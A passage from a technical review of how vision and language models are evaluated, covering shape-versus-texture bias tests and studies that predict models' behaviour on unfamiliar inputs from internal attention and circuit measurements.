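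Cue validity is another possible explanation. Texture is informative on ImageNet photographs, so a model that ignores it may lose useful evidence. The model with the highest shape bias, 0.81, was trained only on pictures with misleading textures and scored 60.2% on ordinary ones. Gavrikov and Keuper suspect that some of the gains from fine detail come from accidental regularities in the datasets, which would raise accuracy only on photographs that share them.

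### Problems with the conflict images

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) raises three objections to the conflict images and their scoring. The first is that the cues are often unclear. When people tried to identify both cues in each image, they named the shape correctly 78% of the time but the texture only 42%. In one image, elephant skin almost completely hides a keyboard.

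This affects the comparison between people and models. Gavrikov and Keuper give the average human shape bias as 0.96. That figure may be partly due to textures that people couldn't recognise, since a person who can identify only the shape will answer with the shape, whichever cue they normally prefer.

Another objection is that a ratio hides how well a model recognises either cue. A model that names the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2% has a shape bias of 0.8, the same as a model with 80% and 20%. The ratio can also rise when a model gets worse at recognising shapes, if its accuracy on textures falls by a larger proportion.

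The usual scoring considers only a small set of labels. Suppose a model ranks "rabbit" first for an image and "cat" second. If "rabbit" is not a permitted label, the scoring records "cat", and the researcher may conclude that the model recognised the shape of a cat. For networks trained on ImageNet, limiting the labels raised average accuracy on the conflict images from 4% to 20% for shape and from 21% to 30% for texture.

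### Testing shape and texture separately

As a replacement, Kim and colleagues built REFINED-BIAS, a set in which each image shows only one cue. It has ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and cheetahs. Each category has 300 source pictures. For the shape images, the researchers extracted the object's contours and drew them in white on black. For the texture images, they cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them.

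| | Conflict images: shape | Conflict images: texture | REFINED-BIAS: shape | REFINED-BIAS: texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78% | 42% | 99% | 87% |
| ImageNet networks, all labels allowed | 4% | 21% | 46% | 63% |

The new score for each image is 1 divided by the rank of the right label among all the model's labels, so first place earns 1 and second place earns 1/2. The model's shape sensitivity is its average score on the shape images, and its texture sensitivity is its average score on the texture images. A ratio of the two can still measure preference.

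An adversarially trained model's high shape bias need not mean that it recognises shapes better than an ordinary model. In Gavrikov and Keuper's study, one of the models trained against the strongest attacks had a shape bias of 0.69, compared with 0.21 for the ordinary model. Kim and colleagues scored shape and texture separately, and a model with that training was less sensitive than the ordinary one to both shape (0.43 compared with 0.56) and texture (0.50 compared with 0.57).

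When Kim and colleagues stored networks with less and less numerical precision, shape bias on the conflict images again rose while accuracy fell, but both sensitivities on REFINED-BIAS declined.

Their results also help explain why earlier studies disagreed. On the conflict images, models with a stronger preference for texture were more accurate when the researchers varied the training of one architecture, as Gavrikov and Keuper had found. When they varied the architecture instead, models with a stronger preference for shape were more accurate, as Oliveira and colleagues had found. On REFINED-BIAS, the more accurate models had a stronger preference for shape in both comparisons.

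That consistency disappears when shape and texture sensitivity are considered separately. Among 32 versions of ResNet-50, models with higher shape sensitivity were more accurate, and so were models with higher texture sensitivity. But across the 14 convolutional architectures, the correlation between texture sensitivity and ImageNet accuracy was about −0.5, calculated from the published figures. This is partly because BagNets, which combine evidence from small patches of an image, recognise textures very well but reach only 46% to 64% accuracy on ordinary photographs. So even with clearer images, the sign of the correlation depends on which models the researcher includes.

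Kim and colleagues interpret the positive correlations among the ResNet-50 models as evidence that using both cues improves performance. General ability is a simpler explanation, because each sensitivity is much like an accuracy score on unusual pictures, and a better model tends to rank the right label higher on almost any picture.

The validation of REFINED-BIAS also depends on prior expectations. The researchers expected four kinds of training to increase the preference for shape. All four did so significantly on their images, but only one did on the conflict images. They take this as evidence that their test is more accurate, which is reasonable only if the expectations are correct. The result also depends on the choice of categories, since none of the four effects was significant when they used categories that neither shape nor texture identifies clearly.

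### Unusual images and ordinary photographs

The most serious objection to all purpose-built sets is that they may measure how a model reacts to strange inputs rather than what it relies on in normal use. Brunswik insisted on "representative design", which means testing people in situations like those they normally face. Geirhos and colleagues considered simpler images, such as sketches, but these were too different from the photographs on which standard networks had trained. They compromised on style transfer, which kept more of a photograph's appearance.

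Burgert and colleagues point out that a model must choose between cues in a conflict image, which ordinary photographs rarely require, and that it may follow the more conspicuous one. Scholten and colleagues cite experiments in which people new to a task also first used the most conspicuous cues rather than the most informative ones.

REFINED-BIAS avoids the forced choice but moves further from ordinary photographs. Its white contours on black can show whether a model can recognise a clock from its outline, but not whether the model uses the outline when colour and texture are also present. For example, two models could recognise outlines equally well even if one of them relied almost entirely on texture in photographs.

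Burgert and colleagues remove one feature from a photograph and leave most of the rest, which comes closer to measuring reliance on that feature. But the comparison between features depends on how much of each the researcher removes. The team found that a filter like the one they used against texture left about half of the fine texture and 80% of the shape information, while shuffling the patches to disrupt shape left all of the texture and only 18% of the shape. ResNet-50 lost more accuracy from the shuffling, perhaps partly because the shuffling removed more of the feature it targeted.

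Comparing models under the same treatment avoids this problem. After the shuffling, people kept 76% of their accuracy, a ResNet-50 trained with modern methods kept 62%, and the standard version kept 28%. The standard model therefore depends much more on intact local shapes than people do, and better training removes most of the difference. The team had chosen mostly photographs that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, which complicates the comparison. Shuffling also adds artificial edges between patches, which may cause some of the loss.

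Conflict images, feature removal and REFINED-BIAS can disagree about the same training method. When Kim and colleagues applied Burgert and colleagues' test to models trained to favour shape, it didn't show the expected shift towards shape. They see this as a failure of the test. Alternatively, the training may have changed how the models respond to conflicting cues without changing what they rely on in ordinary photographs.

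Removing features has the practical advantage of working on any kind of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 models on everyday, medical and satellite images. The everyday models depended most on shape, the medical ones were more sensitive to the loss of colour, and the satellite ones were most affected by the loss of texture. This is roughly what cue validity would predict, since fields and residential areas differ more in surface pattern than in outline. A shape bias measured on everyday objects is therefore little evidence of what a satellite model relies on, or of whether relying on texture is a mistake.

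Varying the strength of a change shows whether the effect depends on using extreme items. Zhao and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 65.5% on the original MMLU questions. Its accuracy was 70.0% when the lengthened right option had fewer than 10 tokens, 75.3% with 10 to 20 tokens, and 84.0% with more than 20. Testing only the longest options would show a gain of 18.5 points, about four times the gain from the shortest. To estimate how much length matters on a real exam, researchers should use length differences that are common on that exam.

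## Predicting behaviour on new inputs from internal measurements

A test set that puts two features in conflict shows which one a model follows, but somebody has to think of the conflict and build the items first. It would be useful to predict the result from measurements inside the model, taken on ordinary inputs where the features agree. In the length study, a researcher would take these measurements on questions whose longest option is right, then test the prediction on questions whose longest option is wrong.

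Li, Kaufmann and colleagues tried this with small models in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, first posted in July 2025.

### Two rules for the same brackets

The models learned to label strings of brackets as true or false. Under a counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening as closing brackets. Under a nesting rule, the brackets must also pair up properly. Every true string in the training data, such as "(())()", satisfied both rules, and every false string, such as "(()(", broke both. A model could therefore label all such strings correctly by learning either rule.

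The new strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but bad nesting, as in "())(()". They are true under the counting rule and false under the nesting rule. Li and colleagues scored accuracy by the nesting rule, so a model that rejects every new string gets 100% and one that accepts them all gets 0%. A score of 0% isn't really a failure, since the training data was consistent with the counting rule.

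They trained 270 transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with 90 each at one, two and three layers. The models also differed in their number of attention heads, starting weights, order of training data and weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small). All 270 were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. On the new strings, 66 scored 0% and 28 scored at least 90%. Another 18, all with a single layer, classified new strings by their first bracket alone, which gives about 55% accuracy.

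All of the new strings break the nesting rule, so a model that rejects unfamiliar strings for some other reason would also seem to have learned nesting.

### Heads that track nesting

You can check nesting by counting from the left, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket. If the count falls below zero, a closing bracket has no earlier opening bracket to match. In "())(()", this happens at the third bracket.

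Li and colleagues looked at where each head attends when the model reaches the end of a string. They call a head hierarchical if its attention depends on this count in one of two ways. A violation-detecting head attends mainly to brackets where the count is negative. A sign-matching head does this only if the count is also negative at the end of the string, and otherwise attends mainly to brackets where the count is not negative. The pattern must hold on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of bracket.

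Of the two- and three-layer models that had such a head on familiar strings, 96% rejected more than half of the new strings. Of the models that rejected more than half, 68% had such a head. The others may not have needed one, because earlier work showed that a transformer can check nesting with its attention spread evenly.

### What equal accuracy rules out

In most comparisons of models, differences in general ability could explain why an internal score predicts accuracy on new inputs. Here, accuracy on familiar strings varies by at most one percentage point, which is far too little to produce the range of 0% to 100% in accuracy on new strings.

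The attention score and the accuracy are also computed separately, from different strings. If attention partly reflects the model's answer, that is less of a problem too, because all the models give nearly the same answers to the familiar strings.

Models with equal accuracy, near 100%, can still differ in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. Models that settled on the nesting rule often did so long after they had mastered the familiar strings. Some may have learned faster than others, and developed both the heads and the rule as a result.

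Models with the same accuracy may still differ in training loss, which also reflects how confident a model is in the right answer. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) concludes that loss on familiar data predicts performance on unfamiliar data better than geometric measures of a model's representations do. It compared language models' loss on unfamiliar code with the effective rank of their final representations, roughly the number of independent directions the representations use. The two had a rank correlation of 0.83, which fell to 0.12 in a partial correlation but only to 0.80 after an adjustment based on a scaling law.

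### Model settings and thresholds

The settings of the bracket models are a more obvious common cause. Single-layer models never learned nesting, and weight decay also affected which rule a model learned. Li and colleagues therefore compared three ways of predicting which models would follow the nesting rule:

- whether the model has a hierarchical head on familiar strings
- a classifier trained on five general statistics of attention, such as the largest weight and the share on the last tenth of the string
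- the model's depth, number of heads and weight decay

The table gives the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen model that follows the nesting rule higher than a randomly chosen one that does not, so 0.5 is chance.

| Predictor | Random split of the models | One combination of depth and weight decay held out |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
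| Model settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |

In the first column, the settings alone predict better than attention does. The second column is a better test of whether attention adds anything, because all the models in a held-out group have the same depth and weight decay. Those two settings therefore can't explain why one model follows the nesting rule and another doesn't. Only the number of heads still varies, and that had no detectable effect, so the settings predictor has to fall to about chance. Attention is still informative, but 0.73 is a much more modest result than the 96% suggests.

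The choice of what counts as a hierarchical head could also have made the forecast look more accurate than it is. Testing on held-out models guards against a classifier fitting accidents of its training group. It gives less protection against a definition or an 80% threshold that researchers choose after seeing how all the models behave. The attention statistics don't use the bracket count and predict about as well, so the forecast doesn't seem to depend on one lucky definition. The strictest check would be to fix the definition and then train a new set of models.

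### Seventy-nine models that form questions

The second task was to turn English statements into questions. From "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", the model should produce "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model can learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. In the training sentences these are the same word. In "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", they are different, and only moving the main clause's auxiliary gives a correct question.

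Li and colleagues examined 79 models of about 19 million parameters each. The models differed essentially only in their random seeds, and all were perfectly accurate on familiar sentences. This is a cleaner comparison than the bracket task because neither the settings nor accuracy on familiar sentences can explain differences between the models.

The researchers looked for a head in the first three of the six layers that gave more than 0.2 of its attention to the main auxiliary on at least 80% of familiar sentences. They found one in 59 of the 79 models, and 76% of those 59 mostly followed the main-clause rule on new sentences. The published figures imply that about 53 of all 79 models (67%) followed the rule, so finding the head raises the probability that a model follows it by only nine points. The head's absence is more informative, since only about 40% of the 20 models without it followed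 the rule.

The team varied both thresholds widely, and models with the head had higher average accuracy on new sentences at every setting. The difference was statistically significant for most thresholds, so the result probably doesn't depend on a lucky choice of 0.2 or 80%.

The measurement can predict which rule a model will follow, but it can't show that the head identifies the main clause. In every familiar sentence, the main auxiliary is also the first auxiliary, so a head that responds to the first auxiliary would pass the same test.

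### Heads that work against the rule

Li and colleagues tested whether the bracket models use their hierarchical heads by making every head attend equally to all the brackets. Accuracy fell by only 0.5% on average on familiar strings, but often changed a lot on new ones. A researcher who tested only familiar strings might have concluded that attention hardly mattered.

The direction of the change depended on the type of head. Models with violation-detecting heads became worse at rejecting badly nested strings, as expected if those heads help apply the nesting rule, while models with sign-matching heads became better at it. Both types of head were associated with the nesting rule about equally strongly, but the sign-matching heads were suppressing it.

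A possible reason lies in the definition of sign-matching. Every new string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so the count always ends at zero. A sign-matching head then attends mainly to the brackets where nothing is wrong, which may draw the model's attention away from the error. Li and colleagues suggest that such heads are either a side effect of learning the nesting rule or a component that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings.

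For this comparison, the researchers classified heads by their attention on the new strings. When they instead used attention on familiar strings, as the forecast does, disabling either type of head tended to reduce nesting behaviour. The example shows that a head can be correlated with a rule and still make the model less likely to follow it, but not that the forecasts from familiar strings mostly relied on such heads.

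In the question task, disabling the chosen heads changed accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Other heads may have compensated, as Rivière and Trott suggested for their larger model. The chosen heads might also only indicate that a model has learned the rule elsewhere.

### Forecasting behaviour and finding its cause

A measure is predictive if it forecasts what a model will do on other inputs. It is causal if changing the mechanism it measures changes what the model does. Evidence for one doesn't establish the other. Sign-matching heads, for example, are associated with the nesting rule but don't help to carry it out. Conversely, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* that some representations in early layers strongly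 affected a model's answers but barely predicted whether those answers were correct. They suggest that the model computes these representations easily whether or not it answers correctly.

Li and colleagues argue that forecasting is a worthwhile goal in itself. They compare their method to twin studies, which can provide evidence about inheritance without altering genes. Someone choosing between two models with the same benchmark score mainly needs to know which is more likely to fail on new inputs. A reliable warning sign helps with that choice even if nobody knows why it works.

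Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, also want interpretations to make predictions, but as a test of whether the interpretations are right. In their example, a translation model is trained on data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that responds to "doctor" could represent the profession or the gender, and only new inputs can distinguish the two. They want claims about a mechanism to be falsifiable and reproducible too, and say attention fails all three standards. The results from brackets and questions suggest that their verdict on attention's predictions is too harsh, at least for small models.

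The argument for finding causes is strongest when someone wants to change the model. If a developer trained a model to have more sign-matching heads because such heads correlate with following the nesting rule, the model might apply the rule less well. A purely predictive indicator can also stop working when the models change, since whatever linked it to the behaviour may be gone. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes similar failures in language models. For example, a classifier may read a concept accurately from a model's activations, even though pushing the activations in the direction the classifier uses doesn't reliably change the model's behaviour.

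Interventions have problems too. Researchers often judge a circuit, meaning a set of connected components, by replacing all signals from outside it and checking whether the model's output is preserved, but this changes the conditions in which the circuit works. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits from four automatic search methods. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, the circuit that did better on a standard score of this kind reproduced the model's answers less well on unseen prompts. Their check on unseen prompts also replaces the outside signals, so it doesn't show how the circuit works in the undisturbed model either.

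Making all attention equal is the same kind of artificial disturbance. Li and colleagues got the same pattern when they replaced each head's attention with its average, and a weaker version when they changed one head at a time. These results make it less likely that the suppression is a by-product of one crude intervention.

### From small models to large ones

The bracket models have at most about 153,000 parameters, and the researchers knew in advance which two rules to look for. They could also train hundreds of copies. A large language model may have many possible rules, none of them fully known, and there may be only one copy to study.

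Huang and colleagues predicted which of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers were correct. One task was to decide whether a price fell between two limits. Using familiar prompts, they located the activations that carry an intermediate result, such as whether the price is below the upper limit. For each new prompt, they copied these activations into the model's runs on several familiar prompts and checked how often it gave the answer that the intermediate result implied. The more often it did, the more likely they judged its answer to the new prompt to be correct.

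On familiar prompts, the causal method ranked a correct answer above a wrong one with a probability of 0.91, slightly below the 0.96 of an ordinary classifier trained on the activations at the end of the prompt. Replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign lowered the classifier's score to 0.63 and the causal method's only to 0.86. The causal method was best on eight of ten altered tasks.

This is the best argument here that knowing the cause makes forecasts more robust. However, the method has to run the model on each new prompt, so it can flag a doubtful answer but can't predict which kinds of prompt will cause trouble. The team also chose alterations they already knew would lower accuracy.

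Experiments with more models are easier to run on images. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) trained 48 models on three styles of picture and tested them on a fourth, such as cartoons or sketches. For each class of object, they extracted a circuit in each training style. Their score is high if the circuits for one class are similar across styles and those for different classes are not. The score's average rank correlation with accuracy on the fourth style was 0.88, compared with 0.73 for accuracy on the training styles.

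These models differed in accuracy on familiar pictures, so general ability could account for part of the 0.88 correlation, but probably not all of it. If we treat the two figures as coming from one comparison, the correlation after adjusting for familiar accuracy must be at least about 0.72, however closely the two predictors are related. But the training method may affect both the circuits and the accuracy. Models trained to find patterns that hold across styles scored high on both, while models with ordinary training scored low.

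Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, set out a competition that applies the design to large reasoning models. The organisers use templates of olympiad mathematics problems to change details, such as the side lengths of a triangle, and recompute the answer. Entrants have to predict whether a model that solved the original problem will also solve most of the altered versions. Every case starts from a correct answer, which serves the same purpose as equal accuracy in the bracket study.

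The organisers tried two simple methods on an eight-billion-parameter model, in a test where guessing would be right 50% of the time. A classifier trained on the model's activations was right 58% of the time, and one based on signs of the model's confidence while it reasoned was right 69%. The first result is barely distinguishable from guessing, since results varied by about 7.5 points. The second may partly reflect how easy the problems are, because a model is likely to be more confident on an easy problem and also more likely to solve its variants. The organisers could control for this by comparing problems that the model solves equally often.
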